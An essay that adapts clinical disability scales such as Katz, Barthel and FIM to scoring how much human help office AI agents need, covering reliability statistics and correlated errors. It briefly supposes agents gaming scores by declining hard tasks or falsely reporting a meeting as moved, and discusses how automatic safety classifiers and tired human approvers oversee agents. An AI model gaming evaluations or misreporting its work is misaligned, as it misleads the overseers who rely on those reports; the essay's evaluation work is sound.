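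| Summarise a document | The summary has the main points and figures, and nothing invented | Layout |
| Explain a procedure | A colleague has the steps from the current staff handbook | Whether the colleague follows them |
| Find a record | The agent has identified the right customer or supplier | Correcting the record |
| Copy figures into a form | Every figure is in the right field | Checking that the original figures are right |
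| Apply a refund rule | The decision and the amount both follow the rule | Paying the money |
| Reschedule a meeting | Everyone invited has the new time, and the old entry is gone | Deciding who should attend |
| Ask about an unclear instruction | The agent has asked before acting on a guess | How well it words the question |
| Report a failed step | The person in charge knows what failed and what remains undone | Fixing the fault |

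The usage data support the first three items most directly. The next three are close to the sales agent's work, which involves looking things up, applying criteria and updating a database. Rescheduling is on the list because it is ordinary office work that affects several people at once.

The last two items cannot come from usage data, because nobody opens a conversation by asking an agent to notice that a step has failed. They are included because they are necessary. If the agent does not report a failed payment, somebody else has to discover it, perhaps when the supplier complains. Some tasks may also look rare in usage data only because people have stopped giving them to systems that do them badly.

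Written out in Katz's manner, the item on meetings might read as follows.

Rescheduling means moving a meeting already in the calendar to another time, on request. It includes finding a time when everyone required is free, changing the calendar entry and the room booking, and telling everyone on the original invitation. It does not include preparing an agenda or persuading anyone to come. The agent reschedules *without assistance* if no member of staff helps between the request and the last notice, though it may use calendar software and ask those invited when they are free. The grade is *intermediate* if a member of staff only chooses between suitable times that the agent has found, and this counts as independent. The grade is *with assistance* if a member of staff corrects the time, adds a missing guest, books the room or approves the change before it goes out. An agent has not done the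 task if it declines the request or reports the meeting as moved when the calendar still has the old time.

Some of these rulings are debatable. A firm might require approval for every change even though the agent never gets one wrong, and that would still count as assistance. Katz made the same choice, counting overprotective help as help even when the observer thought the patient could manage alone. The score therefore reflects the work people actually do, but a manager who wants to know whether the approvals are worthwhile would need a separate trial without them.

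The rater also has to check that the approval is real. Katz and colleagues describe a daughter who said that she supervised her mother whenever her mother moved about. The mother moved about on her own, and the daughter only meant that she was always within earshot. Similarly, a manager may say that she checks every invitation when the email log shows that they go out before she opens them. In that case the agent is working without assistance.

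### One battery or one for each job?

Katz's six items suit almost everybody because everybody eats, washes and uses the toilet. Jobs share fewer tasks. In OpenAI's data on business customers, writing and communication was the most common use overall, but IT and security staff asked for how-to guidance in 60% of their messages, and almost half of software developers' messages were about code. Only a tenth of messages from finance staff involved analysis and calculation. GDPval, an existing test of AI on practical office work, draws on 44 occupations.

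A short list will also miss most of what people do with AI. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks on Claude's chat service made up only 19% of its traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. But the test is not meant to cover the whole job. Katz's index does not cover most of a person's day either, and it is still useful because somebody who needs help with its items needs a helper, whatever else they can do.

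A reasonable compromise is a fixed core with local additions, as in the FIM. Finding records, copying figures, asking about unclear instructions and reporting failures belong in the core, since most office jobs involve them. A customer service department would add refunds, and a personal assistant's agent would need the item on meetings. Each firm should leave the core unchanged and report its additions separately, because otherwise the office battery will soon have as many versions as Katz's list.

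The refund item could easily cause the same problem as laundry. An agent that sorts job applications may never handle a refund, so marking it down for that would be unfair. The firm should leave the item out and record it as untested. Rescaling the total, as the French team did, would in effect give the agent its average mark for a task nobody has seen it do. If the firm later moved the agent to customer service, that mark would be no evidence that it could apply the refund rule.

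## How is the need for help scored?

After a firm has chosen its tasks, someone has to watch the agent do them and grade its work. Clinical raters grade how much another person had to help, so most of their rules define what counts as help. Many of these rules suit an office agent with small changes, but a few don't, mainly because a nurse can see that a patient is about to fall, while an agent's mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

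### From two grades to seven

Katz and colleagues rated people as either independent or dependent in each activity. They counted physical help, direction and supervision as assistance, so a man who washes himself while a nurse regularly stands by for safety is dependent in bathing. They did not count canes and walkers as assistance.

The Barthel Index gives partial credit for most activities done with help. On Mahoney and Barthel's original scale, reproduced in *Barthel ADL Index*, walking earns 15 points if done independently and 10 with help. Moving between wheelchair and bed earns 15 independently and 5 or 10 with help. Feeding, using the toilet, climbing stairs, dressing, bowel control and bladder control each earn 10 independently and 5 with help. Grooming and bathing each earn 5 independently and nothing with help. Someone who needs some help with everything can therefore score 45 or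 50 out of 100. Under the later guidelines, printed on a scoring sheet titled *Barthel Index*, even a minor verbal prompt counts as help, and the middle scores are for patients who supply more than half the effort.

The FIM has seven levels, which CMS's 2004 manual defines. A rater chooses a level by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the patient needs a helper. The version of Medicare's form that took effect in October 2019 instead uses six codes in Section GG, which CMS's *IRF-PAI Manual* (2019) explains. The table shows the FIM's levels beside the closest Section GG codes.

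| FIM level | What happens | Closest Section GG code |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The patient does everything safely, in reasonable time and without aids | 06 |
| 6 | No helper, but the patient uses a device, takes longer than is reasonable, or runs some risk | 06 |
| 5 | A helper only prepares things, stands by, prompts or coaxes | 05 for preparing or clearing up, 04 for standing by or prompting |
| 4 | A helper does no more than touch, and the patient does 75% or more | 04, or 03 if the helper lifts or holds |
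| 3 | The patient does 50 to 74% | 03 |
| 2 | The patient does 25 to 49% | 02 |
| 1 | The patient does less than 25% | 02, or 01 if the patient does nothing |

Percentages of effort are hard to judge by eye. *The UK FIM+FAM* (UK FIM+FAM Users Group, 2012), the manual for a longer British version of the scale, makes this easier by dividing eating into smaller tasks, such as scooping up food and guiding the hand to the mouth. A person who needs occasional help with one of these tasks scores level 4, while someone who needs help at every mouthful, but not with every task, scores level 3.

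A level describes how much of the task the patient does, not how long the helper spends on it. Two patients at level 3 for dressing may therefore need quite different amounts of a nurse's time.

### Is a scaffold a device or a helper?

A stroke patient who cuts his meat with a one-handed rocking knife scores 6 rather than 7 on the FIM, but still gets 06, the top code, in Section GG. Both systems count only people as helpers. Under the British manual, dentures do not count as a device for eating.

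An agent's scaffold is a device because it has no person in it. But every agent needs a scaffold, so if each one took off a point, no agent could reach level 7. It makes more sense to treat the ordinary scaffold like dentures and keep level 6 for agents that need something added to make up for a weakness, such as a program that blocks double bookings.

By this definition, a second AI system that checks the work is also a device. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a check for the company's coding agent. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, examines what the agent is about to do and blocks anything it rates as too dangerous. The agent then usually finds a safer way by itself or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user to approve its actions.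 The agent has had no helper if it finds a safer way by itself, but a user who has to answer it counts as one.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines an agent's user as whoever makes the request, human or AI, so one AI system approving another's actions counts as user involvement. The clinical definition is more useful to a firm working out how many hours of staff time the agent will take. It also counts helpers the firm never sees, such as someone the supplier employs to correct the agent's work before the customer gets it, even if the product looks like pure software.

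The clinical rule on two helpers transfers less well to AI agents. A patient who needs two people gets the lowest grade on both the FIM and Section GG, however much of the work he does himself. This is reasonable on a ward, where two nurses have to be free at the same moment. But a payment that needs two signatures may take each manager half a minute, hours apart. Grading the agent as totally dependent would exaggerate the work involved, so it is fairer to add up the minutes each manager spends.

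### Prompts, clicks and retries

A patient who needs prompting or someone standing by scores level 5 on the FIM. Managers give AI agents similar help. A manager who rewords a request after a poor first result is prompting, one who approves each invitation before it goes out is supervising, and one who writes the instructions for all future invoices is setting up. Section GG codes set-up and supervision separately, a distinction worth keeping for agents because a manager can set up an agent once, at a convenient time, but has to be available to supervise whenever it works.

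If the software retries a failed step by itself, nobody has helped, and the worst that can happen to the score is a 6 for slowness. If a person has to notice the failure and press a button, that is supervision. (Which of several attempts to score is a separate question.)

Approval clicks take up staff time, but they are poor evidence that anybody has checked the work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

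Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code. Still, the decline during a session is hard to explain unless people stop reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. Asking supervisors how careful they were would not solve the problem, because people can misjudge their own vigilance. *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study that tracked the gaze and physiological signals of 36 people working with an agent, found differences between how vigilant people felt and how vigilant they were. A firm that relies on approvals could occasionally plant a bad request, with the real action disabled, to see who catches it, as Anthropic did.

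### Refusals and questions

Katz's team counted a patient who refused a task as not doing it, even when they were sure he could. Under the British manual, a patient who refuses to eat likewise scores 1. The American FIM scored a refusal 1 at discharge. On admission, it scored a task 0 if nobody did it, whether because the patient refused or because the task was too dangerous or medically impossible, so the score alone did not show the reason.

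Section GG has a code for each reason an activity was not done. Staff enter 07 if the patient refused, 88 if a medical or safety problem prevented the activity, 10 if something in the surroundings did, such as missing equipment, and 09 if the patient didn't do the activity before the illness. They may use these codes only if nobody did the activity, so if a patient refuses to wash and a nurse washes him, the code is 01.

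Both parts of this rule are useful for AI. An agent might refuse a refund because the request looks fraudulent, or because it has no access to the payment system. The firm needs to know the reason, because missing access is quick to fix. But if a clerk then issues the refund, the agent should get the lowest grade, because a person did all the work. Otherwise the agent could raise its average by declining everything difficult. If the request really was fraudulent, the agent correctly applied the refund rule by refusing, and it has done the task unaided.

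Questions need similar care, because an agent that never asks may simply be guessing. The nearest published AI counterpart to a clinical assistance scale therefore gives two scores. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) gave an agent workplace tasks with important details missing, such as the date of an interview. Their five-point autonomy scale gives 5 to an agent that finishes alone apart from asking for essential information, and 3 to one that the user has to correct or unblock several times. A separate scale for questions gives 1 for guessing and 5 for asking clearly for everything the agent lacks and then using the answers.

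The agent usually asked for some, but not all, of the missing details. It often finished the task anyway, and the researchers suggest that it could infer enough to do so, but a missing interview date would be hard to infer. The test also cannot measure how much work the agent created for people, because the same AI model acted as the agent, the tools and the user, and a language model did the scoring.

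Using two scores is still a good idea. Questions that only the manager can answer should not lower the agent's score for help, but questions whose answers are in the staff handbook should, because the manager is then doing part of the agent's job.

### One meeting, scored

The item on rescheduling meetings shows how these rules work together. Its seven-level version is an illustration, as is the battery it comes from. The agent gets 7 if no member of staff helps. It gets 6 if staff don't help but it needs an added checking program or takes unusually long, and 5 if staff only approve, prompt or set something up. For levels 4 to 1, the rater uses the FIM's percentages.

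Effort means little for software, so the rater measures each step by how long it would take a person. Suppose a manager asks the agent at 9:00 to move Thursday's budget meeting to the following week. A person would take 5 minutes to find a time, 1 to change the calendar entry, 2 to move the room booking and 2 to tell everyone, 10 minutes in all.

| Time | Event | Staff time | Help? |
|---|---|---|---|
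| 9:01 | The agent asks whether the outside accountant must attend, and the manager says yes | 30 seconds | No, only she knew |
| 9:04 | The agent offers two suitable times, and she picks one | 30 seconds | No, the item allows it |
| 9:05 | The calendar rejects the change, and the agent's second try works | None | No |
| 9:06 | The manager approves the new invitation | 30 seconds | Yes, supervision |
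| 9:20 | An assistant checks the details and finds that the room booking hasn't moved | 3 minutes | Yes, supervision |
| 9:23 | The assistant moves the booking | 2 minutes | Yes, doing part of the task |

The assistant did 2 of the 10 minutes of work, so the agent did 80% and scores 4. If the agent had moved the booking itself, it would still have scored only 5 because it needed the approval and the check. The firm dropped the two-helper rule, but the rule would not have applied here anyway, because either of the two people who helped could have done both jobs.

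Staff spent six and a half minutes on a job that takes ten by hand, even though a score of 4 sounds close to independence. Nearly half of that time went on finding the mistake. The firm needs to know the minutes as well as the level, and *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) similarly recommends counting human labour alongside the quality of the result. Minutes don't show how hard the work was, since a short decision can be difficult. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) grades interventions by mental effort, which depends mainly on how much planning they take. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also considers how often people have to step in and the consequences of the delay.

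Suppose the assistant had never looked. Under Section GG, staff score unsafe or poor work by the amount of help the patient gets. This works on a ward because somebody catches a patient who is about to fall. In the office, nobody would have helped with the room, and the agent would have scored better even though its mistake left eight people standing in a corridor. The rater therefore has to inspect the finished work first and score the repair it needs, whether or not anybody made it, so the agent gets a 4 in both cases.

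### Levels of autonomy

AI researchers and engineers have their own scales for dividing work between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment by remote control, and through the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. For agents, the framework adopts the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues, who named each one after the user's role:

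- L1, operator: the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important step.
- L5, observer: the user can watch and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

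The level names are easy to confuse. In an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng's scale, the names refer to the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

A more important difference is that Feng's levels describe how an agent is designed, whereas a FIM score records how much help a patient actually needed. Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple jobs. The top levels also differ, because a patient at level 7 needs no help but can still call a nurse, while an L5 agent has no way to receive help.

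Feng and colleagues propose a test called assisted evaluation, which comes close to clinical practice. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent with no help. If it fails, the tester reruns the tasks with approvals and rejections only, then with advice, and so on until it passes. If the pass mark is 95 correct invoices out of 100, an agent that gets 88 right alone, 92 with approvals and 96 with advice is at L3. The result is the least help the agent needs to pass, which is useful to a manager planning staff time.

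The method assumes that more help gives better results, which isn't always true. When Somerstep's simulated user joined in, the agent completed more of the workflow but made more errors in individual steps and more unsupported claims. So an agent might pass on one measure and fail on another at every level of help. *ZGCM-1* (2026) notes that a higher level of autonomy doesn't guarantee quality either. In that paper, nine developers of a mathematics and search model rated how independently AI had handled 11 kinds of task in their own research.

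Field data show how much people step in, which is different from how much help the agent needs. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company reports that its own staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Success on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the agent probably did need less help. Among users generally, newcomers let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

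Users don't always interrupt an agent to help it. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough to continue alone. The number of approvals depends heavily on settings. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started with the automatic check switched on, so users will approve fewer actions by hand even if the agent hasn't improved.

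People remain much more involved when they use a chatbot. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to classify 249,834 conversations with Claude, excluding its agent products. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them. The AI did all or nearly all of the work in 18% of conversations overall, but in 59% of those about making presentations. These numbers describe how people chose to work, and some people may have led because they wanted to.

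### Is independence the goal?

Most patients in rehabilitation want to need less help, but a firm may want to supervise an agent even when it no longer needs help. This is the main objection to using a clinical scale to decide what an agent may do. An agent that has moved 500 meetings unaided could still send one payment to the wrong account, and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. Two other reasons to keep people involved are that somebody has to answer for the decisions and that, as Feng and colleagues note, people keep and develop their skills by doing some of the work themselves.

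The objection is right that a high score doesn't settle whether an agent should have permission to act alone. The score shows that the agent took little help with the tasks in the test, and the firm still has to consider how much harm a mistake could do. The score is still useful for planning if the firm records the supervision it chose separately from the help the agent needed. Katz's rules mix the two, because even overprotective help lowers the grade. The FIM manual comes closer to separating them, since under it staff should not let arbitrary hospital limits affect a score. For an agent, the rater could note "approval required by policy" next to the level.

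The testers who approved dangerous commands are evidence against routine approval, not against supervision in general. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this causes friction without necessarily making anything safer, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the agent's plans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that people are often most useful at decision points and when something unusual happens. It adds that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible step, the person has been notified but has no control. For the office agent, this favours having people review plans and irreversible steps rather than approve every calendar entry.

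Disability scholars and activists raise a different objection, that independence is overvalued for people too. The independent living movement, which disabled Americans built from the 1970s on, understands independence as control over one's own life, even if someone else does the washing and dressing. A woman whose assistant dresses her in ten minutes before she leaves for work may be freer than one who spends the whole morning dressing alone. Some scholars add that everyone depends on other people, and that disabled people's dependence just gets more attention.

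The FIM manual lists a patient's ability to direct an aide among the extra things a hospital may record, but none of the 18 items covers it. The British manual describes a man called Bob who could eat unaided with a specially shaped fork but prefers to struggle with an ordinary one, and usually has help to finish his plate. He scores 4, but would score 6 if he used the special fork.

Defenders of the scales can answer that a 4 describes the help Bob gets and is not a judgement on his choice. Somebody still has to be there at mealtimes, and a low score can entitle a person to a paid assistant. This is a good reason to measure help, but not to make a higher score the aim of everybody's treatment.

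For AI, the activists' idea of independence applies to the manager. Like the woman with the assistant, she wants to make the decisions while somebody else does the work. An agent that scores 5 because she approves each payment may suit her better than one that scores 7.

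## Should the score record the best, usual or worst result?

An agent that moves twenty meetings will probably not score the same on all of them. It may manage eighteen alone, need a prompt for one and forget to book a room for another. Patients vary too, and someone who walks to the bathroom unaided at noon may need an arm to hold at three in the morning. In such cases, the Katz index and the FIM record the worst result, while Section GG records the usual one. AI researchers use statistics that roughly correspond to each rule.

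### Good days and bad days

Katz and colleagues told observers to record the most dependent behaviour in the two weeks before the evaluation. A man who washes alone most days but has help getting into the tub once a week is therefore dependent in bathing. One episode of incontinence in the two weeks counts as "occasional accidents". Very small lapses don't count, such as slight wetness that others occasionally notice but the patient does not regard as incontinence.

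Under the FIM's rules, staff record the lowest score if a patient's function differs between places or times of day because, according to CMS, that score shows how much help the patient needs from another person. A patient who does worse at some times because he is tired, has not yet mastered the task around the clock, or lacks the motivation to do it outside therapy still needs somebody there to help. Staff don't lower the score for arbitrary hospital limits, though, so a patient who walks 150 feet under supervision during the day keeps a 5 even if he walks only the 20 feet to his toilet at night.

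The worst result also depends on how long the staff watch. On admission, most FIM items cover three days. At discharge, staff choose a 24-hour period within the last three days and record the lowest level in it, so the score may reflect the worst moment of a fairly good day. The FIM form covers seven days for bladder and bowel accidents, which staff could easily miss in a single day.

For Section GG, CMS's *IRF-PAI Manual Chapter 2* (2019) instead asks for the patient's usual performance over three days, not the best or worst. It also recommends observing patients in different places and circumstances, since these can affect what they do.

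Suppose a woman gets out of bed by herself several times a day but needs somebody to steady her once each night. In Section GG she gets the top code, 06, because she usually needs no help. On the FIM she scores 4, and on Katz's index she is dependent in transfers. Section GG describes her typical day fairly, but a daughter wondering whether her mother can live alone needs to know that she needs help at night.

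None of these three scales records the best result, though some tests of capacity, such as the grip test, do.

### From patients to repeated runs

An AI agent's results also vary, even though it doesn't get tired. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that results can differ even with this randomness turned off, because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load.

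If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the best of *k* runs is 1 when at least one run succeeds, and the worst is 1 only when they all do. The chance of at least one success is pass@k, and the chance that all *k* runs succeed is pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). Testers can estimate both by running a task *n* times and counting the successes, *c*. In the formulas below, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*.

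| Rule | Clinical example | AI statistic | Estimate for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Grip test, best of three | pass@k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) |
| Usual | Section GG | Mean success | c / n |
| Worst | Katz index, FIM | pass^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) |

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, a mean success rate of 80%. There are 120 ways to choose three of those runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. With only two failures, every group of three contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. Testers calculate these scores for each task and then average them across tasks.

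Raising an estimated success rate to a power tends to make pass^k too high. The 80% is an estimate from ten runs, so calculating 0.8³, which gives 51%, is not a safe substitute for counting. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warned against the equivalent shortcut for pass@k and gave the formula in the table.

Mean success only approximates Section GG's rule. If an agent succeeds six times in ten, a rater following Section GG would record a success because the agent usually succeeds, whereas its mean success is 60%.

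### What the best result leaves out

Chen and colleagues also showed how much pass@k depends on being able to recognise a good answer. One of their early coding models solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. But when the researchers chose one attempt per problem without using the test results, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the chosen attempt was correct for only 44.5% of the problems. They describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best attempt.

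The best settings also depend on which result is scored. For another of their models, the best temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.2 when only one attempt counted and 0.8 when the best of 100 did. More varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one, but less variety is better for a user who sees only one attempt. A developer who tunes an agent for a high pass@100 may therefore make its everyday results worse.

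*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because customer service needs every attempt to succeed. In the benchmark, an agent handles a simulated customer's requests, such as returning a water bottle, while following the shop's rules. It succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. The simulated customer words the same request differently each time, so repeated runs show whether the agent can handle ordinary changes in a conversation.

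Pass^k can distinguish between agents that have the same mean success rate. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, and each run is independent. Its pass^8, the chance that it gets a task right eight times in a row, is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Agent B always passes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, so its mean success rate and pass^8 are both 90%. A scores higher on pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight runs, with almost 100% against B's 90%, because retrying helps A but not B.

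B is easier to manage. Once the firm knows which task B fails, it can give that task to a person and leave the rest to B. With A, any result might be wrong, so somebody has to check them all, unless an automatic check can detect when A needs to try again.

Because agents can differ in this way, the mean alone does not determine pass^k. In the original τ-bench study, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks. If all those tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was actually about 25%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

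Researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026) scores customer service agents by it, and *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides it by mean success to measure consistency. Over eight runs, agent B would get a perfect consistency score of 1 despite always failing one task, while agent A would get 0.48. A consistency score should therefore always appear with the mean.

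### How many clean runs are enough?

An agent can score high on every item and still often make a mistake somewhere in the battery. Suppose a firm adds one item of its own to the nine-item office battery and the agent passes each of the ten items 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the agent completes 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of rounds without a mistake, so almost one round in five contains at least one.

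If an agent has never failed, its risk of failure still has to be estimated, a problem surgeons met when keyhole operations became popular. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) noted that surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They recommended a rule they credited to the statistician Hanley. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is more than 30.

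If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. An agent that enters 100 invoices without a mistake could still have a failure rate of 3%. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 invoices without a mistake.

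The rule is easy to misuse when a battery has several items. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 95% level suggests. Suppose the agent completes 100 rounds of the ten-item battery without an error. Each item then has an upper limit of 3%, and combining the ten limits implies that up to 26% of rounds could go wrong. But none of the 100 rounds went wrong, so the limit for a whole round is also 3%. It is better to apply the rule directly to the outcome the firm cares about.

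An upper limit is not a best guess either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using these limits to be cautious can backfire when later decisions depend on them, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. For example, a firm might reject an agent that made no mistakes in 50 runs, because its upper limit is 6%, and choose a clerk known to make mistakes 2% of the time. Fifty runs are too few to show whether the agent is worse than the clerk, so the firm needs more runs or other evidence.

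### When failures are not independent

All these calculations can go wrong if the test repeats the same few tasks. Suppose the 300 faultless runs consist of 10 invoices entered 30 times each. The rule of three appears to give a limit of 1%. But if the agent always gets a given invoice either right or wrong, the test has covered only 10 cases. With so few, the exact formula gives a limit of 26% for new invoices. Repeating each invoice shows whether the agent is consistent, but the test needs more invoices to show how well it handles new ones.

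There is good evidence that models often repeat their mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models science and trivia questions and drew 15 further answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Compared with smaller models, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The largest models tested had about 70 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's biggest systems. If it does, an office manager who asks the agent the same question several times and trusts the repeated answer will miss a greater share of its mistakes as models get larger.

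Mistakes can also recur when different people use the same model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed work by 53 students who wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each question. On 28% of a set of difficult science questions, every student who tried the question got a confidently wrong result from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, meaning that at least 80% of the answers agreed and no more than 30% were correct. Only two or three students tried a typical question, and a few of the official answers may themselves have been wrong, so 28% probably overestimates how often everybody would get the same error. Still, the students' separate attempts clearly did not fail independently.

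Copies of an AI agent can all fail on the same day, whereas patients' bad days rarely coincide except during events such as a flu outbreak. A ward can therefore plan for a fairly steady amount of extra help. Suppose 1,000 firms use copies of the same agent, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms have trouble each day, and rarely more than 20. If the copies share one fault that appears on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 firms have trouble on that day and none do on the other 99. The average is the same, but no support team could help all the firms at once. However, the developer can repair a shared fault once for everybody.

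Using different models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's low score to shared errors, but the weaker models must also have pulled it down. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors.

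Tan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one model made a self-consistent error. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 87% excludes every question that the other model got right. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, so some agreement is due to chance. A second model can probably catch some of the first one's mistakes, but a firm should measure how many before relying on it.

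### Which rule for which decision?

The best result is useful when retrying takes little time or money, failed attempts do no harm, and something reliable, such as a proof checker, can pick out a successful attempt. It can also reveal a faulty test. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

The mean is better than the usual result for planning staff time. Suppose an agent needs no help with 95% of its tasks, but each of the others takes a clerk two hours to sort out. The usual amount of help is none, so the agent would get the top code under Section GG. The mean is six minutes per task, or 20 hours a week if the agent does 200 tasks a week.

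The worst result matters most when the firm wants the agent to work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. But a strict version of Katz's rule would be too harsh, since almost any agent will eventually fail if it runs often enough. A sensible choice for *k* is the number of tasks the agent does before anybody checks its work. If it moves 40 meetings between weekly checks and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it has a 67% chance of getting through the week without a mistake, which may be good enough for moving meetings.

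Some payment mistakes are probably more serious than others, and neither pass^k nor the level of assistance shows the difference. The FIM's lowest score reflects when a patient needed the most help, which may not be when they were in the most danger. An agent that hands the whole job to a clerk gets a 1 without harming anybody. One that sends a customer's bank details to a stranger may get a higher score, because the clerk needs only a minute to correct the address for next time. The rater should therefore record both the level of assistance and how serious each mistake was.

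Rabanser and colleagues weight rule violations by severity, using 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They base their safety score on the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average weight of those violations. They keep this score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

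Their safety score can still hide some of this. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, and one with severe violations in 1% of tasks has the same risk, 0.01 × 1. Most firms would much prefer the first. Under these weights, a severe violation is only four times as bad as a minor one, but a large payment to the wrong account can cost thousands of times as much as a misfiled note. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, which is more useful to a buyer than the two multiplied together. A firm could also list the few mistakes it cannot accept, count each kind separately and apply the rule of three to those that haven't happened yet.

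Testing alone will not show that the worst mistakes are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without such an error. An office agent doesn't need to be that safe, but even a limit of one wrong payment in 100,000 would require 300,000 varied test payments without a mistake. Limiting the damage is more practical, for instance by letting the agent pay only known suppliers and only up to $500, with a person approving anything larger.

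## Does success on hard tasks imply success on easy ones?

Harder tasks tend to produce more mistakes when an AI system is doing one kind of work, but success at one kind is weak evidence about another. A firm that has watched an agent apply a complicated refund rule would still need to check whether it can copy an invoice number. Testing would be much quicker if success on a hard task implied success on all the easier ones. Katz's index relies partly on this idea, because patients tend to regain its six activities in a particular order. They follow that order less strictly than the index suggests, and researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether longer scales such as the FIM have an order at all.

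### Six activities in one order

A Guttman scale, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, is a set of items in a fixed order of difficulty. Anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one, so you can tell which items a person passed from how many they passed. Katz's order, from easiest to hardest, is feeding, continence, transfers, going to the toilet, dressing and bathing. If this order held strictly, a patient who managed four of the six activities would always need help with dressing and bathing.

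Katz's grades follow this order but allow exceptions. Grade A means independence in all six activities, and grade B means dependence in any one. Grade C means dependence in bathing and any one other activity, grade D means dependence in bathing, dressing and one other, and so on down to grade G, which means dependence in all six. Patients who need help with two or more activities but don't fit any of these grades are classed as "Other", such as someone who is incontinent and can't dress alone but can bathe alone.

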